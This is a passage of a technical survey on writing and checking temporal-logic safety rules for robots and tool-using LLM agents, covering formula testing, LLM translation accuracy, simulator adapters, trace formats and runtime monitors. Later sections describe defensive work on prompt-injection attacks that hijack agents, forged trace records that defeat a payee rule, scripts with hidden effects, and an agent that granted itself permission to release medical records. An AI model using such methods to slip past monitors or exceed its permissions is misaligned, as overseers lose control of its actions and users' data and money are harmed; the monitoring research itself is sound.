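This formula is true of any run in which its trigger, the part before the arrow, never occurs. Suppose the robot leaves while the stove is off, and the user then turns the stove on from a phone. The robot never left while the stove was on, so it can stay away all evening without violating the formula.

The third mistake is that even the correct version lacks an assumption. If someone shuts the kitchen door while the robot is on the porch, the robot cannot get back, but its absence still counts as the robot's failure under the formula.

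In the runs below, the robot starts in the kitchen at 18:00. The stove is already on, except in run C.

| Run | Verdict wanted | Stove rule | Without "always" | With trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: robot out 18:04–18:12 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| B: robot out 18:04–18:30 | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| C: robot out 18:01–18:30, user turns stove on at 18:02 | reject | reject | accept | accept |
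| D: as B, but door shut 18:06–18:30 | robot not to blame | reject | accept | reject |

Run D is harder to repair than the others. With the pattern from the previous section, the rule would apply only until someone first shuts the door, so closing it for five seconds would exempt the robot for the rest of the evening. Counting only the minutes when the way back is open is stricter, but a brief closure still restarts the count. Somebody who knows the household has to choose between these two versions of the rule.

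### Testing the formula before the agent

The table is a small test suite for a formula. A team can build one by asking a domain expert for runs that the rule should accept and runs that it should forbid, preferably before the expert has seen the formula. The team then checks the formula on every run. When a result differs from the expert's label, the error is sometimes in the formula and sometimes in the label.

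The next test is for trivial satisfaction. Some formulas are true of every possible run. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise the requirement that, at some time in the first 30 seconds, a car's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

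F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20] speed > 100)

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment and the formula holds. If the speed is above 100 throughout, the formula holds at second 0, so no car can violate it. Replacing the arrow with "and" fixes the formula.

Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that finds such formulas without running the system. It first checks whether a formula is always true or can never be true, then whether any part joined by "and" is redundant, and then whether some predicate has no effect. For the last check, it replaces one occurrence of a predicate with "false" and tests whether the original formula implies the result. The tool must account for how the predicates are related. In "the speed exceeds 100 now or exceeds 80 within ten seconds", for example, the first half has no effect only because any speed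 above 100 is also above 80. Of 87 specifications that 30 volunteers had drawn in a graphical editor, the tool flagged 19. For the five faulty formulas that the paper lists, four analyses took between 7 and 126 seconds and one took eleven hours. Passing these checks does not make the other 68 specifications correct. The stove rule without its "always" would also pass, since some runs satisfy it and others don't.

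The trigger version would also pass, because its fault appears only on particular runs. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore also check each run to see whether the trigger stayed false whenever it could have mattered. Here, the check is G ¬leaves_with_stove_on, which holds on run C, so the pass is vacuous. A vacuous pass can still reflect safe behavior, as when a cautious robot never leaves a lit stove. But if every pass in a test campaign is vacuous, the campaign has not tested what the robot does after the trigger.

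Mutation tests the examples instead of the formula. We change the formula slightly and check whether any example gets a different verdict. If we replace ten minutes with twenty in the stove rule, runs A, B and C keep their verdicts, because their absences with the stove on last 8, 26 and 28 minutes. The examples therefore don't pin down the time limit. A run with an 11-minute absence and the stove on would distinguish ten minutes from twenty. Deleting the stove from the rule, so that the robot may never leave the kitchen for ten minutes, also changes no verdicts. Detecting that change requires an example of a long absence with the stove off, labelled acceptable.

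Software can find these missing examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps a pool of candidate LTL formulas, picks two, and computes a trace on which they disagree. The user only has to accept or reject the trace, and each answer eliminates at least one candidate. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent. In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next, but one candidate requires only that a delivery follows every pickup. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies this candidate but violates the intended rule, so the user rejects the trace and the program eliminates the candidate.

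With a simulated user, the program found all 36 target formulas when it compared every rival formula, and it asked fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial labelled traces. It will do worse with real users, who make mistakes, because it assumes that every label is right. It is also guaranteed to succeed only if the intended formula is among the candidates. None of the candidates had time limits, so the program could not have found the stove rule's ten-minute limit.

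These tests probably won't reveal that run D is missing, because they only vary what is already in the formula, and the formula doesn't mention a door. A domain expert might think of the door, but showing them the formula is a poor way to find out. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of STL formulas would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture-the-flag. Their answers were right 45% of the time on average. Participants tended to approve the formulas, so they did worse on the faulty sets.

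A plain-language translation helps if it follows the formula closely. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses fixed templates to turn formulas into English, such as "always φ holds". These sentences are clumsy, but if "always" is missing from the formula, it is also missing from the sentence. A language model writes smoother explanations but may describe what the author probably meant instead of what the formula means. The expert should also name one run that the sentence allows and one that it forbids. Greenman and colleagues suggest that asking for such examples might have prevented one misreading in their study, in which people took a rule about what happens after a red light to mean that the light blinks forever.

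### How well language models translate

Most recent translators from English to temporal logic use large language models (LLMs). According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), LLM-based translators outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks. In their review, Dantas and colleagues still call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct on one benchmark. PDDL describes a planning task by its objects, starting state, possible actions and goal.

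*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems, generated from templates in three toy settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise ("invert each individual stack of blocks"). The benchmark grades an answer by converting both the answer and a reference answer into graphs of objects and facts, adding the facts that must hold whenever the goal is reached, and checking whether the graphs match.

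Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote PDDL that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, reached 34.2% after training on the benchmark's own training set. Both models date from 2024. Many errors had little to do with understanding English. The models kept adding object types, which are common in published PDDL but absent from two of the three settings, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested more models on a sample of the same benchmark and found that most still struggled to produce fully correct PDDL.

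Newer models do much better on an easier task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 the setting and the list of objects, and asked them to translate only the goal, which an employee of their company had written in ordinary English. The models got between 92% and 96% of 90 cases right. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the given setting, and the correct response was to refuse. Each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of those 45, even though the researchers had revised the prompt to discourage it. An invented translation is dangerous in a safety rule because it looks like a finished one.

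The newest models with published scores for translating requirements into temporal logic are from late 2025. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Fifteen requirements are too few to rank the models reliably. Models released since then probably score higher.

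The pattern of errors is more informative. One requirement permits a manual override except under two specified conditions. Only 17% of the translations were correct, and four of the six models failed all five times. A typical wrong formula was

G((automatic ∧ ¬condition₁ ∧ ¬condition₂) → X override_permitted)

The formula requires the system to permit the override when neither condition holds, but does not forbid it when either one holds. If either holds, the left side is false and the formula is true whatever the system does, as with the stove rule's trigger. Asking the same model again, or taking a majority vote, would not have exposed this mistake. In all, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated.

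Translators also get predicates wrong. In three test settings, *GinSign* (2025) found that two earlier translators got the structure of the temporal operators right in 95% to 100% of cases, but their accuracy fell to between 39% and 74% when the predicates also had to match those of the system. GinSign's own method, which matches phrases to the system's list of predicates, reached 93% to 98%. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports the same weakness in GPT-4o, which often invented predicates or used names that the system did not have. Giving GPT-4o five worked examples raised its share of well-formed formulas from 67.4% to 78.2%, but its share of correct formulas only from 8.3% to 14.7%.

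### What "Very Low" certainty means

Dantas and colleagues rated their nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim starts at High and loses one level for each of four weaknesses it has: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. The PDDL claim lost three levels and ended at Very Low. It lost none for conflicting results, but it rests on a single benchmark, so there were no other results to compare.

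A grade of Very Low means that the reported figure is likely to differ substantially from what more and larger studies would find, not that the claim is false or that translation is necessarily bad. A reader can safely conclude from Planetarium that a formula may parse and still be wrong, but 24.8% is not a reliable guide to how a current model will do on a stove rule. The same caution applies to the other six claims graded Very Low, including the one about how much is lost by blocking an agent's unsafe actions.

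Two claims received a Moderate grade, which means that the figure is probably close but could be substantially off. One is that language models write well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time. When three of the review's authors screened a set of papers again in September 2026, they all excluded three of the four studies cited for that claim, because those studies concern translation in general and involve no agents. The review kept the studies and disclosed the problem, along with ten eligible studies that its first search had missed.

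### Drafting with a language model

The best argument for using language models is that people are not very accurate either. Researchers scored 72% and GPT 5.2 scored 83%, but on different sentences, so the figures don't show that the model is better. They do suggest that a model's first draft is worth having. Automatic checks can improve the drafts. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small models, which a company can run on its own computers, with symbolic checks of their output. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 68.5% to 78.6%, and that of Mistral-7B from 7.1% to 40.0%.

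Errors in the drafts are hard to see, which is a reason not to rely on them. A wrong formula usually parses and resembles the right one, and participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve what they were shown. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model checker given a wrong formula can pass an unsafe plan. A correct proof of the wrong rule may be worse than no proof, because people then stop looking for errors.

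It is reasonable to have a language model draft the formula if the evidence that the final version says what was meant comes from somewhere else. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a fixed list of predicates, so that it only has to supply the logic, and inspecting every implication by hand. It also makes sense to request several drafts and compute a trace on which they differ, as Roy and Huang's program does, since a domain expert can judge a run of the robot without reading any logic. The expert's example runs should stay out of the prompt, or the model may write a formula that fits only those examples.

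## Making every simulator report the same facts

A formula such as the stove rule refers to facts like "the robot is in the kitchen", which code must compute from a simulator's data. If two simulators compute "in the kitchen" differently, the same formula expresses two different rules. To prevent this, each simulator has an adapter that translates its data into a shared form.

The shared form has to define every predicate, fix the units and the coordinate frame, and set the layout of the trace. To connect a simulator to *Scenic*, a language for describing test scenes, a developer writes a small library and an interface layer (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020). The library defines the simulator's object types and the geometry of its world. The interface layer converts scenes into the simulator's input format and, if things move, passes the simulator's state back. Scenic works with driving,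 robot and flight simulators and with the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

Fremont and colleagues also give an example of a coordinate-frame mistake. Someone who wants a car to point within 5° of the road's direction might write "facing −5 to 5 degrees". But Scenic measures that angle from north, so on an east–west road the car would face across the traffic.

Each simulator's adapter should do as little as possible. If adapters pass on positions and states, and one shared program computes the predicates, a mistake in the definition of "in the kitchen" is the same everywhere and needs fixing only once. However, the traces get large. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents...* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves space by recording only the facts that its rules mention, but a later rule may need a fact that nobody recorded. The paper checks tool-calling agents in eight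 harnesses, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. Its system computes each predicate first and gives the model checker only true-or-false values, so the checker never handles text or files.

### "In the kitchen" in two simulators

Suppose the robot stands in the kitchen doorway and watches a pot for ten minutes with the stove on. The doorway runs through a wall 20 cm thick. Two invented simulators describe the moment like this:

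| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's position | (4.1, 1.5, 0), in metres, third number is height | (410, 0, 150), in centimetres, second number is height |
| Kitchen ends at | far side of the doorway, 4.2 m | near side of the doorway, 4.0 m |
| What must be inside | centre of the robot's base | whole body, 25 cm in radius |
| "In the kitchen" | true | false |

The robot is in the same position in both simulators, but the stove rule passes in A and fails in B. Converting B's numbers to metres and swapping its axes would not change this, because the simulators also differ in where the kitchen ends and which part of the robot counts.

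A shared definition settles both points. For example, the robot is in the kitchen if the centre of its base is between 0 and 4.0 m east and between 0 and 3.0 m north of the kitchen's south-west corner. With this definition, the robot is outside in both simulators. If whoever wrote the rule decides that a robot in the doorway is close enough to watch the stove, the eastern limit becomes 4.2 m in both.

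A robot that stops almost exactly on the line is still a problem, because a rounding difference of a millimetre can put it inside for an instant and restart the ten-minute count. One remedy is to count the robot as back inside only when it is at least 20 cm past the line.

Simulators may also define "collision" differently. One may report any contact between two bodies, including a tyre touching a kerb. Another may draw a box aligned with the map's axes around each car and report a collision when two boxes overlap. The box around a diagonally parked car has empty corners, so two cars can "collide" without touching. To test an adapter, we can set up the same dozen situations in every simulator, including awkward ones like the doorway and the diagonal car, and compare the predicate values.

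### How often the simulator takes readings

Even with identical definitions, two logs of the same run can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a car closes in on a truck and then drops back, and the gap between them is 1.9 + 2(t − 3.5)² metres from t = 2 to t = 5 seconds.

| Time (s) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap (m) | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.98 | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
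| In the 1 s log | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| In the 0.1 s log | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the log with one reading per second, the smallest gap is 2.4 m, so the car keeps the gap rule with a robustness value of 0.4. In the log with ten readings per second, the smallest gap is 1.9 m, so the car breaks the rule with a robustness value of −0.1. The agent, the traffic and the physics are the same in both logs, and nothing random happened in either. Simulators that use the same rate can still disagree, because one that took its readings once per second on the half-second would record the dip.

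If the gap changes by at most v metres per second and readings are h seconds apart, the gap can fall at most vh/2 below the smaller of two neighbouring readings, because it has to recover by the next one. Between seconds 3 and 4, v is 2, so the log could miss a dip of up to 1 m with readings every second, but only 0.1 m with readings every tenth of a second. A margin of 0.4 m in the one-second log therefore does not show that the car kept the rule. Alternatively, the simulator can track the gap at every physics step and log the smallest value since the last reading.

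Infrequent readings can also create false violations. Suppose the robot leaves the lit stove at 18:04:10, comes back from 18:10:20 to 18:10:40, and returns to stay at 18:16. Neither absence lasts ten minutes. But a log with one reading per minute misses the short visit and shows the robot away at every reading from 18:05 to 18:15, which looks like a ten-minute absence and breaks the rule.

The trace's timestamps must also use simulated time, not the computer's time, because a fast simulator can compute ten minutes of household life in one minute. For a language-model agent, the shared definition also has to specify whether simulated time passes while the model is thinking. Twenty decisions at 30 seconds each use up the whole ten minutes if it does, and none of it if the simulator pauses.

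### Simultaneous facts and missing values

One action can change several facts at once. If a tool moves $100 from a savings account to a current account, one balance falls and the other rises. If a trace lists the two changes one after the other, $100 is missing between them, which breaks a rule that the total must stay the same.

Splitting an action also distorts limits that count positions in the trace. Suppose a refund requires a policy check within the last four positions, and the agent checks the policy, looks up the order and issues the refund, using one call for each. With one position per call, the refund comes two positions after the check. If the lookup returns four facts and each gets its own position, the refund comes five positions after the check, and the rule fails. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou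 and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each tool call exactly one time point, which holds every fact the call makes true. The paper warns that splitting a call by mistake causes no error message.

Values can also be missing. Kekatos and colleagues treat a predicate as false if something it refers to does not exist, so a medical record that nobody has created yet is never "outside its permitted domain". The effect of this convention depends on how the rule is worded. If the robot's position is missing, "in the kitchen" and "outside the kitchen" are both false, so the robot counts as outside under a rule that uses the first predicate and inside under a rule that uses the second.

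The gap rule has a similar problem on an empty road. There is no gap, so "the gap is at least 2 m" is false, and the car breaks the rule with nobody in front of it. The formula should be

G(vehicle_ahead → gap ≥ 2)

A failed sensor is different, because there may be a truck ahead that it did not detect. The adapter should mark the sensor's value as unknown so that the monitor can leave the verdict open. Repeating the last good reading could hide the dip to 1.9 m.

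Data types cause subtler mismatches. In Fu and colleagues' language, the text '1', the whole number 1, the decimal 1.0 and the value "true" are all different. If one harness passes a payment amount as a number and another passes it as text, "amount = 100" can be true only in the first, unless an adapter converts the values.

### One event format for tool-using agents

A tool-using agent has no position or speed, so its trace is a list of events. Kekatos and colleagues propose a canonical event with six parts:

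| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 14:05:10 |
| Actor | the agent |
| Kind | tool call |
| Tool | send_money |
| Arguments | payee: Riverside Plumbing, amount: 120 |
| Labels | financial |

The kind can also be a tool result, an observation or a user message. An adapter for a new domain mostly maps tool names onto standard operations. When Kekatos and colleagues moved from simulated medical evacuation to simulated military supply, they needed about forty lines of new content.

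Software that sits between the agent and its tools should record these events. An agent hijacked by a malicious email may misreport its actions, but this software records the calls the agent actually makes. It can also block calls, which Kekatos and colleagues tested in a closed-loop experiment described in a later section.

The actor matters because an agent may be able to approve its own actions. In one test, Kekatos and colleagues' agent could use the tool that grants permission to release medical records. It granted itself permission and then released a record, which satisfied the rule requiring permission. They fixed this by accepting permission only from someone other than the agent.

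Another mistake was in the mapping. The code that checked permission to open a data channel searched by the destination's security domain, while the code for sending a record directly searched by the partner's name. The hand-written tests all missed this difference, but randomly generated tests exposed it when the monitor refused all 33 legitimate attempts to open a channel.

A record of tool calls alone is incomplete. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent runs a script called audit.py while editing a document. The script secretly creates a forbidden folder, and a later step deletes it. The list of calls shows only that the script ran, and the folder is gone by the end. To catch such cases, Fu and colleagues also observe the computer's state after each event.

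They measured how much these observations matter on 800 attack tasks. Looking only at the final state changed 24.6% of the security verdicts, and using no observations of the computer changed 47.0%. When the malicious code was inside a tool, removing the observations changed every verdict, and the measured attack success rate fell from 100% to zero. These attacks were designed to have hidden effects, so ordinary runs would probably show a smaller difference.

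### Five rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which has the same first author, tested what existing recordings can support by converting them into events and checking them with MonPoly. No agent was run, so the agents' random choices were fixed and verdicts could differ only because of the rules or the mapping.

The recordings came from three benchmarks. AgentDojo contains planted instructions meant to hijack agents that do banking, travel booking and office work. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge, which appeared earlier, contains records labelled safe or unsafe.

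The researchers wrote five rules of the same form, which require an earlier approval for any action that

- deletes or cancels something
- disables a protection
- moves money
- sends data out
- changes a device or setting.

The first rule, for example, is

G ∀a. (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

A list of keywords matched each tool to a type of action, so any tool with "delete" in its name counted as destructive. One STAC chain searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation and deletes the entry. The first two calls produce no event, so the monitor receives only an approval followed by a destructive action, which satisfies the rule.

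| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | it has no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across 22 models, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks. With GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, early enough in principle to prevent the harm. But the rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, so the researchers recommend using them to choose runs for a person to review, not to block calls.

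MonPoly, VeriMon and the independently developed DejaVu agreed on the 347 STAC attacks. All three read the same event log, so their agreement is good evidence that they apply the logic correctly, but it can't reveal a mistake in the log.

The researchers found such a mistake in the AgentDojo mapping. The keyword "ack", meant for acknowledgements, also matched tools such as "invite_user_to_slack", because "slack" contains it. As a result, 595 calls counted as approvals and switched off the rules for the rest of their runs. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

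Even the corrected keywords agreed fully with hand-made labels for only 47 of 54 tools. Using the hand-made labels for those tools raised AgentDojo detection to 79.9% and false alarms to 43.9%, with no change to the rules. Comparisons between two agents or simulators should therefore use the same mapping for both.

### Why the rules reduced to a list of risky actions

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval. "O approved(a)" is then always false, and the first rule becomes

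G ∀a. ¬destructive(a)

This formula simply prohibits destructive actions, and a list of forbidden tool names would give the same verdicts. In banking, where attacks and legitimate tasks both move money, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

Better logging would not have helped, because each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve anything later. STAC averages 2.6 user messages per run, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 attacks. By comparison, in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything, the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations. Approvals are therefore easy to record if the test includes a user who can give them. However, τ-bench has no attacks, so it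 cannot be used to measure how many the rules would catch.

The missing timestamps, mentioned earlier, likewise rule out any test of timed rules, because the traces show only the order of calls.

### Forged records

Rules that use more of the trace give an attacker more to forge. As described earlier, one planted line could defeat the rule about known payees. Trusting only names that come from tool results doesn't prevent this, because a malicious email also reaches the agent in a tool result when the agent reads its inbox. A similar rule for email recipients already had this restriction, and the planted line still defeated it in 99% of the runs that the rule had flagged.

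The definition that worked links each name to a lookup the agent made:

known(p) ↔ O(lookup(t) ∧ X result(t, p))

A payee p is known if the agent earlier made a lookup t, and the next event was that lookup's result and contained p. The old and new definitions performed equally well on the original recordings, so the old one's weakness shows up only if somebody attacks the record. Requiring the result to be the next event could fail for an agent that makes two lookups at once, because the results may arrive in either order. Giving each call an identifier and repeating it in the result would avoid this.

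### What current formats record

The researchers propose that every event have twelve fields. The two most widely applicable formats for agent traces cover some of them. Harbor, a platform that runs agents on benchmarks, documents the first, the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), in *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*. The second comes from OpenTelemetry, a project that standardises monitoring data from software. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the format's fields for language models.

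| Proposed field | ATIF (version 1.4) | OpenTelemetry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| timestamp | yes | yes |
| actor | user, agent or system | agent identifier, message roles |
| tool | yes | yes |
| action (its type, such as "delete") | no | no |
| object, recipient | only inside the arguments | only inside the arguments |
| source | partly: links each result to its call | partly: call identifier |
| session_id | yes | yes, as a conversation identifier |
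| approval_id | no | no |
| state_before, state_after | no | no |
| trust_domain | no | no |

Both formats have the call identifiers that the known-payee rule needs, but neither has a field for approvals or for the state of the environment. A team could record these in the extra fields that ATIF allows, but those fields would be portable only if other teams used the same names and meanings.

How the software fills in the fields also affects whether the record is accurate and complete. For the coding agent OpenHands, Harbor builds the trace after the run from the agent software's own event files. If the agent can write to those files, it can change the record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording chat messages optional, so a log may not show a user typing "yes, go ahead".

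Other formats make different compromises. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) converts every step into a role and a piece of text, so a monitor would have to extract the payee from the text again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) includes an event type for human intervention and stores content separately, so that private data can stay out of a published trace. Without that data, a monitor could check the known-payee rule only if the trace replaced each name with a consistent code. The annotation tool in *Annotrace* (2026) needs adapters for six trace formats. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), finds that few formats cover all of tool calls, memory, messages and changes in the outside world.

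Even with a shared trace format, each test environment has its own way of starting tasks and receiving actions. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier et al., 2026) counts more than 300 benchmarks for agents and several competing platforms, including Harbor, NeMo Gym, HAL and OpenEnv, each with its own interface. It proposes a common interface that combines Gym, an interface from reinforcement learning, with the Model Context Protocol, through which language models find and call tools. After each action, a CUBE environment returns an observation, a reward, whether the task has ended, and additional information. The environment can also accept a random seed, which helps reproduce its random draws.

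CUBE has no standard field for an approval or for simulated time. An environment can provide an optional text summary of its internal state, but each benchmark's designer writes that text, so summaries from two kitchen environments could describe the same stove differently. Lacoste and colleagues also require every benchmark to include a few tasks with known correct behaviour and a scripted agent to run them, which would be useful for safety rules as well. If the expected predicates came with those tasks, a tester could check a new adapter before any real agent used it.

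## Judging a single run with a monitor

Once the simulators output the same facts, a monitor can check each trace against the formula. By then the agent, the environment and the simulator have made all their random choices, so the monitors in this section always give the same verdict for the same trace.

### From the stove rule to a program

The past-time version of the stove rule is G ¬(out S[10,∞) out), where "out" means that the stove is on and the robot is not in the kitchen. The formula seems to require a search through the whole past at every moment. In fact, only one thing about the past matters, which is how long "out" has held without a break. The monitor therefore needs only a timer and three states:

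- Clear: the stove is off or the robot is in the kitchen. When "out" becomes true, the monitor starts the timer at zero and moves to "counting".
- Counting: if "out" becomes false, the monitor stops the timer and returns to "clear". If the timer reaches ten minutes, it moves to "broken".
- Broken: the monitor stays here, because nothing can undo the violation.

Here it is on an invented trace:

| Time | Event | State afterwards | Timer | Verdict |
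| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18:00 | Robot, in the kitchen, turns the stove on | clear | off | no violation yet |
| 18:03 | Robot leaves | counting | 0 min | no violation yet |
| 18:09 | User turns the stove off by phone | clear | stops at 6 min | no violation yet |
| 18:20 | User turns the stove on by phone | counting | 0 min | no violation yet |
| 18:26 | Robot returns | clear | stops at 6 min | no violation yet |
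| 18:28 | Robot leaves | counting | 0 min | no violation yet |
| 18:38 | Timer reaches ten minutes | broken | 10 min | violated |
| 18:40 | Robot returns | broken | off | violated |

The robot's first absence lasts 23 minutes but breaks no rule, because the stove is on for only the first six and last six minutes.

The event at 18:38 comes from the monitor's own clock. A monitor that ran only when something happened in the house would not report the violation until 18:40, and would miss it if the recording stopped at 18:39. If the robot returned at exactly 18:38, the monitor would have to process the return before the alarm, because "out" is already false at that moment.

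For LTL on finite traces, software can do this construction automatically. A standard algorithm turns any formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that makes one move per event. Another method, called progression, keeps a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy and rewrites it after each event. With the refund rule, (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund, an event that is neither a refund nor a check leaves the formula unchanged, a check turns it into "true", and a refund before any check turns it into "false".

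*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that progression reaches the right verdicts if the program that simplifies the formulas is powerful enough. A weaker simplifier can delay a verdict. For example, "always a, and eventually not a" is impossible, but a program that simplifies each half separately will not detect this.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

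"No violation yet" can mean that the rule can no longer be broken, that all is well so far, or that the agent still has something to do. Four-valued runtime verification separates these cases. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) defines the values as follows:

- Satisfied for good: every continuation of the run satisfies the formula.
- Violated for good: every continuation violates it.
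- Provisionally satisfied: the run would satisfy the formula if it ended now, but some continuation would violate it.
- Provisionally violated: the run would violate the formula if it ended now, but some continuation would satisfy it.

The 2014 paper uses ⊤ₚ for "presumably true", while Xiao and colleagues use it for "permanently true".

In the table above, the first six verdicts are "provisionally satisfied" and the last two are "violated for good". The stove rule is never satisfied for good, because the robot could always break it later. The refund rule is satisfied for good as soon as a check happens.

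The provisional values depend on how we write the rule. The future-time version, G F[0,10] ¬out, also becomes permanently violated at 18:38. But it is provisionally violated at 18:03, 18:20 and 18:28, because a run ending at any of those times would end with the robot out. This version is better for showing what the robot still has to do, and the past-time version is better for counting violations.

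### Which rules a monitor can decide

A monitor can in principle detect every violation of a safety property, but it can never reach a final verdict on some other rules, such as "every request is eventually acknowledged", an example from Amjad and colleagues. After any finite trace, the run could continue with only unanswered requests, which would violate the rule, or with only acknowledgements, which would satisfy it.

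Adding a deadline makes the violations detectable. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for metric temporal logic (MTL) that needs only the text of the formula. The test is to rewrite F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F ¬φ, then count the negations in front of each "until" that has no time limit. A monitor can detect all violations if every count is odd, and all satisfactions if every count is even.

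In G F[0,10] ¬out, only the outer operator has no time limit. It has one negation in front of it, so all violations are detectable. Without the ten-minute limit on the inner operator, the test applies to both operators. The inner one has two negations in front of it, so the test guarantees neither kind of verdict.

Researchers disagree about what "monitorable" should mean. For example, a rule might require a robot to stay in the kitchen until it serves dinner. A monitor can report a violation if the robot leaves first, and satisfaction once it serves. But a robot that waits in the kitchen forever also breaks the rule, and no finite trace can show this. The rule is still monitorable under a common definition, which requires only that a final verdict always remains possible. It also meets the definition used by Amara and colleagues, which requires a monitor to catch either all violations or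 all satisfactions, because a monitor can catch every satisfaction. Calling a rule monitorable therefore doesn't assure a tester that a monitor will catch every violation.

*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) reports that 44% of the formulas in an earlier set of experiments fail even the common definition.

### When the simulation stops at its time limit

If the simulator had stopped at 18:35, seven minutes into the last absence, a fair report would be "no violation in 35 minutes, with an absence still in progress after seven minutes". Calling this a pass would hide that the robot was three minutes from a violation.

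It is better to run the simulation for ten more minutes and judge only the absences that began by 18:35. By 18:45 each of them has either ended or broken the rule. This works for any single deadline, but no extension is long enough to settle a rule that something must "eventually" happen, with no deadline, so the report should list that rule as "undecided".

If the agent itself ended the session, nothing more will happen, so the provisional verdict becomes final. The trace therefore has to record why the run ended.

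### Inactive, pending and broken contracts

ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built for tool-calling agents, uses these verdicts to compute the three contract values introduced earlier. A contract is IDLE if its assumption is permanently violated, FAIL if only its guarantee is permanently violated, and ACTIVE otherwise.

Suppose a contract's assumption is that the policy service never returns invalid data, and its guarantee is that the agent eventually confirms every refund. After a refund, the guarantee is provisionally violated, but the contract's value stays ACTIVE because the confirmation may still come. If the session ends without one, the value becomes FAIL. If the policy service returns invalid data first, the value becomes IDLE, and the missing confirmation does not count against the agent.

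ACTIVE covers three situations that a tester may want to separate: no refund occurred, the agent confirmed every refund, or a confirmation is still pending. The first is a vacuous pass, so it helps to report the contract values together with how often refunds occurred.

The researchers also used ContrAgent to grade 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where success depends on the final state of a database. They wrote 37 rules based on the benchmark's policy documents. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at each of those tasks.

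Nearly all of this gap comes from one rule against messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successful and compliant attempts rises from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. A total count of violations can therefore reflect one formatting rule more than it reflects safety.

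The contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from another benchmark, SOPBench. Correcting every error in the most influential predicate would have raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the misses came from gaps in what the contracts covered.

### What different monitoring engines handle and cost

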